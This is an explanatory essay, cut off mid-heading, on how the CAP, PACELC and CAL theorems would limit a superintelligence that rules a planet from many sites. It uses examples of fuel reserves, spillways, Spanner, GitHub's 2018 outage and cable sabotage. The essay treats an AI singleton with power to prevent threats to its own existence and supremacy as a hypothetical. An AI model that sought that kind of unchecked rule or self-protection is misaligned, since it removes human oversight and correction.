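# Consistency, availability and partition tolerance in a distributed superintelligence

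## A single AI running in many places

A distributed system is a group of computers that work on a common task and coordinate only by sending one another messages. Banks and search engines run on such systems, and since the 1980s computer scientists have proved theorems about what these systems can and cannot do. According to the best known, the CAP theorem, when messages stop getting through, each computer must either hold back its answer or give one that may be out of date. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field, would face the same limits if it ran in many places. It is an open question how far it could remain a single agent while its parts cannot reach one another.

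An agent that rules alone is usually called a singleton, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. He says it would have the power to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and to exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

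A superintelligent machine is only one possible singleton. Bostrom also counts a world dictatorship and a democratic world republic, and he says a singleton need not be monolithic and could contain a great variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. It could even have nobody in command. If all advanced individuals came to hold fundamentally the same values, they would together make up an "agency" in his broad sense. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Singleton* adds that a singleton need not micromanage its domain. The definition specifies what the top-level agency can do but leaves almost entirely open how it is built, so it does not settle whether an AI split in two would still qualify. But a singleton's two defining powers have to work wherever a threat might arise or a rule might need enforcing, so geography matters.

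### Why one AI would occupy many sites

Electricity is the most obvious reason to run a single AI in many places. AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, roughly what New York state uses, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of any single facility, so the company began joining facilities together. GeekWire reported that Microsoft linked data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta, about 700 miles apart, to run as one system. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* concluded that companies could spread one very large training run over dozens of sites thousands of kilometers apart without slowing it much. The world's AI hardware is already spread across many places. In September 2026, Epoch AI's public tracker, *AI data centers*, covered 86 sites and estimated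 that they held 44% of global AI computing.

None of this shows that a ruling AI would have to *decide* things in many places. A training run can stop when a cable breaks and resume later. An AI could also conceivably do all its thinking in one enormous building and use cameras and machines to observe and act on the rest of the planet. It would never make conflicting decisions in different places, but it would lose control of any region whose cable failed. One earthquake or missile could also destroy it, which is hard to reconcile with the first of Bostrom's two powers.

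It would also be slow to respond at a distance. In *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023, first published in Japanese in 2018), Takahashi observes that the distance between an agent's main computing elements limits how fast it can respond. An agent can try to reduce the delay by placing copies of itself in advance near where it will need to act. Computer scientists would call each copy that may act without asking first a node or replica. A simpler word is *site*, meaning a location where part of the AI runs and can make decisions, which excludes a camera or robot arm that only follows commands.

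So the case for many sites rests on a fairly strong inference from what ruling a planet involves. Engineers use the same design for ordinary services, copying each one onto several servers so that it keeps answering when one of them fails. Gilbert and Lynch explain in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* that, to stay consistent, these servers must agree on every update and on the order of the updates.

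### Sites, messages and partitions

Gilbert and Lynch, who proved the CAP theorem in 2002, use a very simple service in which several servers maintain a single value and clients ask to read or write it. For the AI, the servers are its sites, and a client is anything that sends it a request, such as a power station, a ministry or another part of the AI. Suppose the value is the amount of fuel left in a reserve. A *write* changes the recorded value, as when one site releases 40 of 100 units and records 60. A *read* asks for the current value. Until a *message* about the release reaches them, the other sites still have 100 on record, and this outdated figure is called *stale state*. The time the message takes to arrive is its *latency*.

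A *partition* is a period in which messages between two groups of sites are lost, though everything within each group may work perfectly. Partitions are awkward because a site cannot tell from silence alone what has gone wrong. The distant site may have burned down, it may be working normally behind a broken cable, or its message may just be late. Gilbert and Lynch remark that in practice a message that is late enough may as well be lost.

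Any designer would want both strong consistency and availability. *Strong consistency* (technically, linearizability) means that the sites behave as if there were one copy of the data, so every read reflects the latest completed write. *Availability* means that every request to a working site eventually gets an answer that is not an error. This is a weaker requirement than it sounds, because there is no deadline for the answer.

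Consistency and availability conflict only where the right answer can change. Gilbert and Lynch give the example of a service that returns π to 100 decimal places. Every server can store the digits and answer without consulting another, so the trade-off described by the CAP theorem does not arise. Much of what a superintelligence knows, such as physics, would be like this. The trade-off would apply to facts that change, such as the level of a fuel reserve, because a server cut off by a broken cable could hold an outdated value.

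*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that today's teams of AI agents are enough like servers for the vocabulary of distributed systems to fit. Each agent works from its own local context, the agents coordinate by exchanging messages, several work at the same time, and any of them can fail. When teams of up to five agents divided twenty programming subtasks among themselves, they ran into the conflicts over shared work that distributed systems theory predicts. The fit is imperfect, since agents communicate in natural language, which is ambiguous, and can fail by misunderstanding a task as well as by crashing. These differences make coordination harder than it is for servers. Even if a superintelligence did away with the ambiguity, a broken link could still stop its parts from exchanging messages.

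### Agreement in belief, in decision and in goal

The question of whether a divided AI is "still one" combines several questions. Its parts might agree in *belief*, where a site's beliefs are just the information about the world on which it acts. They might agree in *decision*, settling on the same answer to a question that concerns them all. They can do this without behaving identically, as when one site digs and another pumps to carry out the same choice. Or they might agree in *goal*, pursuing the same aims, which is called *goal coherence*.

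These can differ. For example, two sites might manage a river above a town, using an east spillway and a west one. Opening either spillway relieves the river, but opening both floods the town.

On Monday, one site receives a report of heavy rain and the other receives a report of a crack in the dam. Neither site has seen the other's report. Each concludes from its own report that the east spillway should open. The sites have the same goal and have made the same decision, but their beliefs differ.

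On Tuesday both sites have the same reports and aim to keep the town dry. Either spillway would do equally well, so their shared aim and facts don't determine which to open. One site opens the east and the other opens the west, and the town floods. A rule fixed in advance, such as "east, if in doubt", would have prevented this.

By Wednesday an intruder has changed the second site's aims so that it cares only about the turbines on the east channel. Both sites have the same reports, and both open the east spillway. Nobody watching the river would notice anything wrong until the turbines need more water than the town can take.

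Team theory, a branch of economics, studies groups whose members share a single objective but hold different information. *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in this situation, using problems from law, finance, medicine and software engineering. For each problem, the researchers identified the minimal set of facts needed for a correct decision, then either gave all the facts to one model or divided them among several that could talk to one another. Dividing the facts lowered the success rate by 22.9 percentage points, averaged over eight models. The rate fell by another 19.9 points when the models had to find their facts in the source documents.

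All participants in these tests worked toward the same payoff, but the teams still made worse decisions than one model with all the facts. The results are weaker evidence about a superintelligence, because no partition was involved. The models communicated badly, which training partly corrected. Far more capable agents would probably close most of that gap as long as their messages arrive.

Goals may be easier to keep in common than beliefs, because an AI can copy them. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of part of Bostrom's later book, notes that digital minds could be duplicated at will, which could give them well-aligned goals, and that at least some of them could also share memories. Shared goals are more robust than shared memories, because copies start with the same goals and keep them until something changes them, while sharing memories requires a working link every time something new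 happens.

### Seven sites and a broken network

Suppose an AI governs a planet from seven sites, A to G, which all start with the same program and goals. A network failure cuts A, B, C and D off from E, F and G. Sites can still exchange messages within each group, but not between the groups. All seven sites keep running, and both groups keep receiving requests.

Two of their decisions are urgent. One concerns a reserve of 100 units of fuel that any site can draw on. That was the last figure all seven sites received. A region served by the group of four now asks for 70 units, and a region served by the group of three asks for 60. The reserve could cover either request alone. If both groups approve, the AI has promised 130 units out of 100, and neither group can see the error in its own records. If both refuse, the two regions go short while fuel goes unused. The AI could let only one group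 approve requests, but both groups would need to know which one, and they can no longer ask each other.

The other matter is a proposal to replace the AI's current plan for defending a coastline, which the AI was considering shortly before the failure. The proposal had reached every site, but the sites had not yet decided whether to adopt it. Work due to start tomorrow on both sides of the break depends on which plan is in force. A reserve can be divided into shares, but joining half of one sea wall to half of another may be worse than building either one in full.

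When the network fails, the seven sites have the same goals and nearly the same beliefs. An hour later their beliefs have diverged, because A has heard of a request that E can't learn about without a message. Whether their decisions also diverge depends on what the AI has its sites do in the meantime, which could include waiting. Their goals seem least likely to diverge, because every site stores the same goals, and these stay the same without communication if nobody alters them. The goals could still diverge if the pending change affects them, or if sites that learn different things come to want different things.

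Must an AI in this position accept stale or divergent states at some of its sites? If so, which kind of agreement does it lose between them, that of belief, decision or goal?

### How little there is to go on

Very few people have written about this directly, and Takahashi comes closest. He considers an agent that tries to dominate its rivals by acting through copies of itself. He argues that the copies are constrained by the CAP theorem and by an earlier result on consensus, the problem of getting sites to agree on one value even though some may fail. From these results and the speed of light, he infers a limit on how quickly a distributed agent can be guaranteed to respond, and hence on how much advantage it can gain by copying itself. He grants that an agent that can wait can often avoid these difficulties. The inference is reasonable, but it goes further than the CAP theorem, which concerns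 whether an answer ever comes and does not limit how fast it can come. Takahashi writes about competition between agents and does not ask what happens to the beliefs or goals of the copies.

In the short blog post *thinking about parallel computing for thinking*, scijones (2024) speculates that a hivemind could "splinter" and still act quickly, provided that a later repair process brings its parts to agree on what happened. Without this eventual agreement, scijones would not count the swarm as one mind. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (Curtis, Adams and colleagues, 2026) reports on a meeting about much larger hypothetical intelligences built around black holes, for which signal delay might matter more than available power in determining whether each is one coherent mind or a loose federation.

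Other work applies ideas from distributed computing to today's AI agents. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) likens the CAP theorem to a tension between having all agents understand a fact in the same way and answering quickly. The analogy concerns slow agents more than broken network links. The blog post *Multi-agentic Software Development is a Distributed Systems Problem* argues that the classic impossibility results do not depend on how clever the participants are, which applies almost unchanged to a superintelligence. A brilliant site E might guess accurately what site A has done, but it could not be certain. The post leaves the CAP theorem as an exercise for the reader. It suggests that teams of programming agents may not need to tolerate partitions, but an AI that governs a planet could not safely assume the same.

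## What the CAP theorem proves, and what it leaves open

In 2000 Eric Brewer, a computer scientist at Berkeley, conjectured at a conference on distributed computing that no web service could guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance at the same time. Web businesses wanted all three. Their billing records had to be exact, and their sites had to stay up, especially under the heaviest traffic, when sites tend to fail. Two years later Gilbert and Lynch defined his terms exactly and proved the conjecture in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*.

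The trade-off was known before the CAP theorem. In *A Critique of the CAP Theorem*, Kleppmann (2015) traces it to research on duplicated databases in the 1970s, and thinks people rediscovered it when the web's commercial growth led many companies to spread their data across several places.

### What the three words mean

Most of the work lies in the definitions, because the proof takes only about a page.

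*Consistency* here means the strong consistency of the previous section. All reads and writes must fit into a single order, as if each had happened at one instant. Operations that overlap in time may go in either order, so a site that reads the fuel level during a release may give the old figure or the new one.

*Availability* requires an answer to every request, however badly the network is failing. Brewer had asked only that almost all requests succeed, but Gilbert and Lynch note that this difference does not affect the result. Error messages don't count, because a system could otherwise be available by returning an error every time, as The Paper Trail's *The CAP FAQ* points out.

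*Partition tolerance* means that the other two guarantees must hold even if the network loses any number of messages. Unlike them, it describes the conditions under which the system has to work.

Gilbert and Lynch begin with an *asynchronous* network, which has no clocks and in which a message may take any length of time to arrive. A site can rely only on its own calculations and the messages it has received.

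### The proof on seven sites

Suppose the AI with seven sites has a method that satisfies all three requirements. The network splits as before, with sites A to D on one side and E to G on the other, and the last fuel figure they all received is 100 units.

In one possible history, a region requests 70 units from site A. A releases them and records that 30 are left. It can't send this update to E, F or G, but it still has to complete the request because an available system must respond.

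In another possible history, nobody asks A, B, C or D for anything. After a while a client asks E how much fuel there is. E must also respond, and since nothing has changed, it must answer 100.

In the combined history, A releases 70 units and records 30 before the client queries E. The network has lost every message between the groups, so E, F and G have received exactly what they received in the quiet history, and the method again makes E return 100. But strong consistency requires 30, because the release was complete before the query. The method therefore fails, and because the argument assumed nothing about how it works, so does every other method.

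That generality is why even a superintelligence can't get around the theorem. E has the same information in two situations that call for different answers. Guessing doesn't help, because if E sometimes answered 30 at random, it would sometimes do so in the quiet history, where 100 is right. The argument holds for groups of any size, including a single isolated site.

The argument requires a write that E could not have predicted. If every site had known for a week that A would release 70 units at noon, E could rule out the history in which A released nothing, and could answer 30 without receiving any message. Each part of a superintelligence could probably predict much of what the other parts do, so the theorem would affect a superintelligence less often than it affects a database. It would still apply whenever A was responding to something that E couldn't see.

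The proof also shows only that a bad case exists. The Paper Trail stresses that the theorem does not indicate how likely that case is, and that one stale read in millions is enough to break the guarantee. A system could run through a whole partition without giving a wrong answer if nobody changed anything, but it could not guarantee this beforehand.

### Late messages, clocks and time-outs

A designer might allow stale answers only when the network loses messages, and require strong consistency the rest of the time. Gilbert and Lynch prove that without clocks, a system that always responds can't guarantee even this. The proof takes the history in which E wrongly answers 100 and stops it just after E has answered. If the messages from A were only slow, and all of them now arrive, the network has lost nothing, yet E has already given a stale answer. E couldn't have waited until it was sure,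 because if the messages had been lost it would have waited forever. So in such a network, an AI whose sites always respond has to accept stale state even when no messages are lost.

Gilbert and Lynch next suppose that every site has a timer, all the timers run at the same rate, and a message either arrives within a known time or never arrives. Clocks help, but the main result still holds. The only change to the proof is that the quiet history must last as long as A's release takes, so that E's timer shows the same reading in both cases.

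The second result, about networks that lose nothing, no longer holds. E can request the current value from a central site and wait for the longest time that a request and its reply could take. If a message takes at most 150 milliseconds to arrive and a site takes at most 20 to process it, that limit is 320 milliseconds. If no reply has arrived by then, a message must have been lost, and E gives the latest value it has. E therefore gives stale answers only when messages are lost.

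An AI would also benefit because after 320 milliseconds E knows that its fuel figure *may* be out of date, though not whether it is, and can act more cautiously. This depends on the known maximum, but The Paper Trail argues that most real networks may not have one, because clocks drift and machines hold messages up while they retry or pause. In practice someone has to choose a time-out by judgment, and a site will sometimes treat a slow link as broken.

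Gilbert and Lynch also define *Delayed-t consistency*, which limits how long sites can stay out of date once the links work again. When every message arrives, the system must be strongly consistent. When some messages are lost, an operation may overlook an earlier one. But once the network has gone longer than a fixed time *t* without losing a message, any new operation must take account of every operation completed before that interval began.

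They show how to achieve this with one central site, which could be C in the example. To read, a site sends a request to C, and if no reply comes in time, it uses the newest value C has sent it. To write, a site sends the new value to C. If C doesn't acknowledge it in time, the site confirms the write to its client anyway and keeps resending the value. C numbers the writes in the order they arrive and sends each one repeatedly until every site has acknowledged it.

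This method gives an awkward result for the fuel reserve. A releases 70 units, and C records that 30 are left. E has lost contact with C and still has 100 units on record, so it releases 60 and records 40. After the repair, E's write reaches C, which places it after A's. Soon all seven sites agree that the reserve holds 40 units, but the AI has promised 130 units out of 100. Delayed-t consistency makes the records agree without undoing what the sites did in the meantime, and reconciling those actions is a separate problem. The guarantee also depends on an interval in which the network loses no messages. On a planet with enough links, some message might always be going missing, and then the guarantee, taken literally, would never apply.

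### Waiting or answering, one request at a time

Designers can't choose whether a network will partition, so the common summary of the theorem, "consistency, availability, partition tolerance: pick two", overstates the choice they have. Gilbert and Lynch encourage this summary when they conclude that any two of the three are achievable. Kleppmann treats partition tolerance as an assumption about the network, and warns that a system built on the assumption that partitions never happen may do anything at all when one does, such as deleting data or failing to respond even after the network is repaired.

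A system can be both consistent and available while its links work, but has to give up one or the other when they fail. A *consistency-first* system (CP, in engineers' shorthand) refuses some requests to avoid divergence, while an *availability-first* system (AP) answers all of them and risks divergence. The theorem doesn't guarantee either property, and a badly designed system may have neither.

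Different operations can follow different policies. During the partition, E could report the last fuel level it heard but refuse to release any fuel. Online shops similarly let customers browse a slightly old stock list but require exact records when they take payment. The policy can also change with the circumstances. An airline can sell seats on a half-empty plane using figures that are a few minutes old, then require exact ones as the plane fills up. E could safely release 60 units from a reserve that last stood at 100,000, as long as the other group couldn't have used up nearly all of it. It couldn't safely do so from a reserve that last stood at 100.

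The AI would have to settle these policies before the links failed. Afterwards, the two groups could not discuss which of them should wait.

### Kleppmann's objections

Kleppmann accepts that the theorem can be proved but doubts that it is useful. His first objection is to its definition of "available". Engineers usually measure availability as the share of requests that a service answers successfully within some time limit, over months of operation. In the theorem, a method is either available in every possible case or not available at all. A service that sends all its writes through one leading server might succeed 99.999% of the time and still count as unavailable, because a client who can't reach the leader can't write. The theorem also sets no limit on response time, so a service that took a week to answer every request could count as available.

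Another objection is that the definition requires only working sites to respond, so a program could meet it by shutting down every site that loses contact with the majority. E, F and G would shut down, A to D would keep running, and the AI would technically count as consistent and available throughout. Kleppmann regards this as an unintended loophole. It is also a serious design option for an AI, since a site that has switched itself off can't contradict the others, but the regions that depend on E, F and G would be left without a government.

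His most damaging point is that availability has no deadline, so a site that loses contact can wait for the repair, answer correctly, and still count as available. The proof therefore works only if some partitions never end. Kleppmann thinks that in practice they do end, after seconds or perhaps hours. If one did last forever, no news would ever cross it, so the two groups could never come to agree. He concludes that the original proof doesn't support the usual lesson that partitions rule out strong consistency but allow weaker kinds, because both are possible if partitions always end and neither is possible if they can last forever.

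Kleppmann then repairs the argument. In his version, sites have timers and never crash, which closes the loophole. The network may delay messages without limit, but he considers only histories in which every message eventually arrives. He proves that even then, a system that always responds will sometimes give a stale answer, because a site may have to respond before a recent write reaches it. *Eventual consistency*, the guarantee that sites reach the same state once updates stop and all messages have arrived, remains possible if every site keeps a copy and sends each write to all the others. Kleppmann calls this difference the key result of CAP, but adds that it is arguably not very interesting. He would retire the theorem and instead ask whether each operation has to wait for the network, treating a partition as a very long delay. An operation that has to wait may take as long as the partition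 lasts. Other operations, such as adding an appointment to a phone's calendar in a tunnel, are unaffected.

The part of the theorem he leaves intact is still a problem for an AI that has to act, because many of its decisions have deadlines. In the seven-site example, work on the sea wall starts tomorrow, so a partition that lasts a week while the cable is repaired does as much harm as an endless one. The proof is easy to adapt. We require E to answer by tomorrow instead of *eventually*, and suppose that no message arrives before then. E will have the same information whether or not the other group has adopted the new plan. This goes slightly beyond the published theorem, but it doesn't require endless partitions or any doubtful assumption about clocks. The problem disappears if a decision can wait a month and partitions last a few hours, because the AI then loses only some time.

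### Applying the theorem to a mind

Gilbert and Lynch proved their result for a single value that clients read and write. Choosing between two plans for a coastline doesn't much resemble this. Galmiche, Lang and Pym (2024), in *Minimalistic System Modelling*, prove a more general theorem that doesn't involve reading or writing. They describe a system only by the behaviors its parts can show and which combinations of those behaviors are acceptable.

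Their theorem needs a condition that they call *entanglement*. Roughly, one part can make a change that leaves the other with no next action that would be acceptable both with the change and without it. Suppose this holds and what one part does never limits what the other can do, as when no messages pass between them. Then the system can't both avoid unacceptable combinations of actions and let each part go ahead whenever it is called on. The original CAP theorem is a special case.

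This gives a fairly simple test for any decision an AI might face, which is whether the isolated site has an action that would be acceptable whatever the other group has done. For the sea wall, it probably doesn't. Building to the old plan is wrong if the others adopted the new one, and building to the new plan is wrong if they did not. For the fuel, it depends on the numbers. If A, B, C and D can never release more than 70 units between them, E can grant a request for 20 whatever they have done, and no conflict arises. Superior intelligence can't overcome the theorem, but it might help by finding actions to which the theorem doesn't apply.

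In the theorem, a request comes from a client outside the system who expects a reply. Many of an AI's requests would come from the AI itself. E might want to know the fuel level only because it is planning next month's deliveries, and if it can't find out, it can plan something else. For questions like this, availability is partly up to the AI. The closest equivalent to an outside client's request is an event that imposes a deadline. When a river rises behind a dam, something will happen within days whether or not the nearest site makes a decision.

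What counts as an answer is also different for a mind. A database that replied "100 units at nine o'clock, unknown since" would not have given the current value, so by the theorem's standard it would have failed to answer. But E can believe exactly this, and its belief will be true in both histories. Google's Spanner, a database spread over many data centers, can similarly report how things stood at a stated moment in the past, and during a partition sites on both sides can usually still do this correctly. So the CAP theorem implies that some parts of a divided AI must do without up-to-date information, but not that any part must believe something false. This loss of agreement in belief is much milder than it first appears, although it becomes more serious when a site has to act. E can believe that the reserve holds between 30 and 100 units, but it has to either send the 60 units or keep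 them.

#### When refusing is a decision

Refusing a write to a database does little harm, because the account balance stays the same and the customer can try again later. An AI that governs a planet could seldom refuse to act without harming people. If both groups refuse to release fuel, two regions run short. If both suspend work on a sea wall, it will be unfinished when the storm season begins.

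Refusing to act has one advantage over the alternatives, which is that two groups that both refuse at least don't contradict each other. If delay does little harm and the situation is stable, as when the AI is deciding whether to merge two ministries, waiting is clearly the better choice. Otherwise the AI has to compare the harm of delay with the harm of conflicting actions. The CAP theorem shows that it can't always avoid both, but doesn't establish which is worse.

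#### What has to stay strongly consistent

An AI observes some facts and creates others by deciding. The amount of fuel in a tank is an observed fact. If the tank leaks, all seven sites may agree on a wrong figure, because strong consistency ensures a common record, not an accurate one. Which coastal plan is in force is a fact that the AI creates. If one group has recorded the old plan and the other the new one, nobody can find out which is right by inspecting the coast.

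Strong consistency therefore matters most for decisions that allow only one outcome, such as who gets the last units of fuel, which plan applies, and which site commands a particular machine. It doesn't matter for unchanging knowledge such as physics, and it matters less for observations, since sites can keep separate lists and merge them later. If this is right, only a small part of what a superintelligence knows needs coordination, but that part includes much of what ruling involves.

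Goals that nothing can rewrite are like the laws of physics, in that sites don't need to communicate to keep the same version. But if the AI can revise its goals, a revision is a write like any other, and a partition can leave some sites with the new version and others with the old. The CAP theorem therefore bears directly on goal coherence only where goals can change. This is an inference from the theorem's definitions, and nobody has proved an equivalent result about minds.

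### Engineering partitions away

This would matter less if good engineering could prevent partitions. Google has probably come closest with Spanner, whose traffic travels only over links and routers that Google controls, except for the last stretch to outside customers. Each data center typically has at least three independent fibers connecting it to the rest.

In 2017 Brewer, by then a vice president at Google, assessed Spanner, which he had not worked on, though he admitted to a bias in its favor. He called it "effectively CA" because it is always consistent and is available more than 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. Its users rely on it so completely that they often don't write code to handle an outage. He thought his theorem still applied to Spanner, which puts consistency first when a partition occurs. Usually the side with a majority of the copies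 carries on, and users on the other side have to wait. He attributed the achievement mainly to the network and to years of careful operation, not to Spanner's famously accurate clocks.

By Brewer's figures, network problems made up 7.6% of Spanner's incidents, while more than half came from users' own mistakes. Individual data centers and whole regions lost contact with the rest, but no incident divided one large set of data centers from another. The two biggest outages came from software bugs that affected every copy of a database at once. Brewer thought the main risk of a partition came from a faulty update that broke several routes together, rather than from a cut fiber. An AI that ran the same program at every site would be exposed to the same kind of failure, which laying more cable would not prevent.

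He also defended Spanner by arguing that when a region loses contact with the database, the customers there have often lost their own connection too, so they don't notice that the database is unavailable. This argument would not carry over to a government, because a river could keep rising or an army could keep advancing while the site responsible for dealing with it was cut off.

#### Forty-three seconds at GitHub

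Even a very short partition can do lasting damage. GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) describes how routine work on faulty optical equipment broke the link between the company's main East Coast data center and the nearby network hub. The link was working again after 43 seconds, but GitHub's service took 24 hours and 11 minutes to recover fully.

GitHub kept copies of its databases on both coasts, and a program with instances in several places selected which copy should accept writes. When the main data center, on the East Coast, lost its connection, the remaining instances formed a majority and switched writes to the West Coast. But the East Coast servers had accepted a few seconds of writes that they hadn't yet copied west, including 954 in one busy group of databases. Once the connection was restored, users' new changes went to the West Coast. Each coast now held changes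 that the other lacked, so GitHub could not safely switch back.

Before engineers could intervene, the West Coast databases had taken in nearly 40 minutes of new data. The engineers decided to keep all of it, although this made the service unusable for many people, because programs in the east had to reach across the country for almost every database call. They also paused some features to protect data users had already submitted. Restoring the databases from backups took hours. By the end, more than five million notifications to other companies' software were waiting, and the system discarded about 200,000 of them because they had expired. GitHub reported that it had lost no user data, but its staff were still sorting out some of the stranded writes by hand nine days later.

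The vote among the instances worked as GitHub had configured it and clearly settled which servers were in charge, but it could not recover changes that existed only on the other side of the break. GitHub could have prevented this by making every write wait for confirmation from the far coast, but that would have slowed writes on ordinary days too. For a superintelligence, the incident suggests that the harm from a partition depends less on how long it lasts than on how many incompatible things the two sides do before they reconnect, and a fast AI could do a great many in 43 seconds.

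#### How often cables break

The submarine cables that connect continents carry about 99% of the world's internet traffic and needed more than 170 repairs in 2025, according to *Submarine cable resilence*, a page from ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies. That number is not unusual, since TeleGeography's *Is it sabotage* gives an average of 199 faults a year between 2010 and 2023. Faults per kilometer have fallen, however. The International Cable Protection Committee, an industry group, reports in *Media Enquiries & Frequently Asked Questions* that the number of faults has stayed steady while the network grew from 1 million kilometers in 2014 to about 1.7 million in 2025.

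Few of these faults cause a partition. ICPC explains that most damage doesn't interrupt service, because operators immediately reroute traffic. Two groups of sites lose contact only when every route between them fails at once. If three cables connect them and each is down 1% of the time, all three will be down at once for a millionth of the time, or about half a minute a year. A fourth cable would cut this to a third of a second.

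That calculation assumes that the cables fail independently, and often they don't. ITU's *International Advisory Body on Submarine Cable Resilience Report of the Working Groups* (2026) warns that a large share of the world's traffic passes through a small number of narrow sea routes, and that repairs are taking longer in some regions. Some places have no second route. When a volcanic eruption severed Tonga's only cable in January 2022, almost the whole country was offline for weeks. A site in such a place would need a policy for partitions lasting weeks.

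#### Deliberate cuts

Fishing gear, ships' anchors and other accidental human activity cause 70–80% of cable faults, and ICPC puts deliberate damage at under 1%. The low figure for deliberate damage could only partly reassure a ruling AI, because it reflects who has had a reason to cut cables so far. In November 2026 a Finnish court jailed the captain and a crew member of the cargo ship *Fitburg* for damaging two telecommunications cables in the Gulf of Finland. gCaptain's *Finnish Court Jails Cargo Ship Captain, Crew Member for Baltic Sea Cable Sabotage* (2026) reports that the court found they had acted intentionally when the ship dragged its anchor gear along the seabed for about 130 kilometers. Both men deny wrongdoing, and the captain plans to appeal.

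States have prepared for larger attacks. According to MarineLink's *NATO Allies Disrupt Russian Subsea Cable Sabotage Exercise* (2026), two Western officials told Reuters that Russian submersibles had rehearsed disabling cables near Svalbard that spring, using a weapon designed to leave no trace. Cutting a cable can also control what an enemy can do, as in 1914, when British forces cut German cables and so pushed German messages onto networks that Britain controlled.

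Kleppmann explicitly assumes that no malicious actor is blocking messages indefinitely when he says that partitions end within hours, so his view doesn't cover an opponent of this kind. The figure of half a minute a year for three cables is also of little use if such an opponent can cut all three on the same night.

A superintelligence could no doubt guard its cables better than anyone does now, and back them up with satellites. But an attacker that did isolate a region could exploit either response to the partition. If the AI put consistency first, the cut alone would stop the region's sites from making any decision that needed agreement from sites outside it. If the AI put availability first, the attacker could then ask each side for the same 100 units of fuel and be promised 200 in total.

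## How distance limits unity even when every link works

Even an AI that could protect every cable would have to wait for its messages. News from the far side of the planet takes about a tenth of a second to arrive, and until then the receiving site has no more information than if the link had failed. The CAP theorem doesn't cover this delay, because it sets no deadline for an answer. Other theorems quantify the wait, which could seem very long to an AI that thinks very fast.

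### What strong consistency costs on an ordinary day

Suppose the link between the two dam sites works perfectly, but a message takes 100 milliseconds to cross it. Before opening its spillway, each site records that it is about to do so, then checks for the same record from the other site and stops if it finds one. If both sites start at the same instant and finish checking within 80 milliseconds, neither has received the other's record yet, so both spillways open and the town floods.

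This couldn't happen with a single copy of the records, because one entry would have come first and the site making the later entry would have seen the earlier one when it checked. So sites that behave like a single copy can't be this quick. A write and a read must together take at least as long as a message between sites, however clever the sites are. Kleppmann lists this among several lower bounds on waiting, most of them older than the CAP theorem.

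The bound applies to the sum of read and write times, so a designer has some choice about which operation waits. An AI with accurate clocks and very regular links could date its decisions slightly ahead. Site A would announce at noon that a release of fuel takes effect 100 milliseconds later. Every site would change its record at that later moment, so any site could answer questions about the reserve without waiting. Ordinary networks are less regular, and under strong consistency, reads and writes must each take at least half the difference between the network's longest and shortest message delays. Congestion can greatly increase the longest delay.

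Weaker guarantees require less waiting. Kleppmann reports that the strongest one that never makes a site wait for the network is *causal consistency*, combined with a guarantee that the copies eventually converge. Causal consistency means that nobody sees an effect before its cause. *Quantifying and Generalizing the CAP Theorem* (Lee, Bateni and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with an online bulletin board. Sally posts that her son is missing, and later that he is safe. Joe replies that this is good news. A reader who gets Joe's reply before Sally's second post will think Joe is pleased that the boy is missing. A causally consistent system holds the reply back until the post it answers has arrived. An AI could run this way without pausing to wait for the network, and none of its sites would act on the cancellation of an order it had never seen. But both spillways could still open, since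 neither site's entry caused the other's.

In 2012 the database researcher Daniel Abadi summed up the choice in a formula, PACELC (pronounced "pass-elk"). If there is a partition (P), a system trades availability (A) against consistency (C). Else (E), it trades latency (L) against consistency (C). He argued that the tradeoff between latency and consistency had influenced the design of real databases more than CAP had, because partitions are rare and latency is always present.

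A system can make one trade-off while its links work and a different one when they fail. Yahoo's PNUTS database let users read from a nearby copy that might be slightly out of date, which made reads faster in normal operation. During a partition, it refused updates to any item whose master copy was out of reach. An AI might well want the same combination, using slightly old information in normal operation and acting cautiously when links fail.

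### The CAL theorem

Abadi also remarked that availability and latency are arguably the same thing, since a system that takes forever to answer is simply unavailable. Lee and colleagues turned this remark into an equation. They call it the CAL theorem, with latency in place of partitions:

$$\bar{A}_i = \max\left(O_i,\ \max_{j \in N}\left(\mathcal{L}_{ij} - \bar{C}_{ij}\right)\right)$$

Here $\bar{A}_i$ is the *unavailability* at site *i*, the longest time a request from outside has to wait there. $\mathcal{L}_{ij}$ is the *apparent latency* from site *j* to site *i*, meaning the longest time between an event at *j* and the moment *i* takes account of it. It includes the message's travel time, the time spent computing, and any disagreement between the two clocks, because measurements at a site can't separate them. $\bar{C}_{ij}$ is the *inconsistency*, or how out of date *i*'s information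 about *j* may be. If it is zero, the system is strongly consistent. $O_i$ is the *processing offset*, the time *i* must hold its own new entry to handle events in the right order. $N$ is the set of sites.

Suppose sites A and E, on opposite sides of the planet, keep a shared list of storm reports. A message takes 100 milliseconds, and computing and clock error add another 20, so the apparent latency is 120 milliseconds. Each site can add its own reports immediately, so the offsets are zero. If someone asks E for the list and E must include everything A has recorded up to that moment, E may have to wait 120 − 0 = 120 milliseconds. Each millisecond of staleness allowed shortens that wait by a millisecond. If E's list may be 50 milliseconds out of date, the longest wait is 70 milliseconds, and if it may be 120 milliseconds out of date, E can answer at once.

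When the link fails, the latency becomes infinite. E must then either use information about A that grows older without limit or wait without limit for fresh information. This is the CAP trade-off, an extreme case of the trade-off between waiting and freshness that E faces even when the link works. The theorem follows almost immediately from its definitions, so it is not especially deep, but it shows how much a given delay reduces consistency.

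Lee and colleagues suggest that a network is partitioned once the delay is so long that a system gives up trying to communicate, and that each application sets its own limit. A cash machine might give up after a few seconds. A site that has to act within 10 milliseconds can never consult one on the far side of the planet in time, so for that decision the two are always partitioned, even when every cable is intact.

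#### When every part depends on every other

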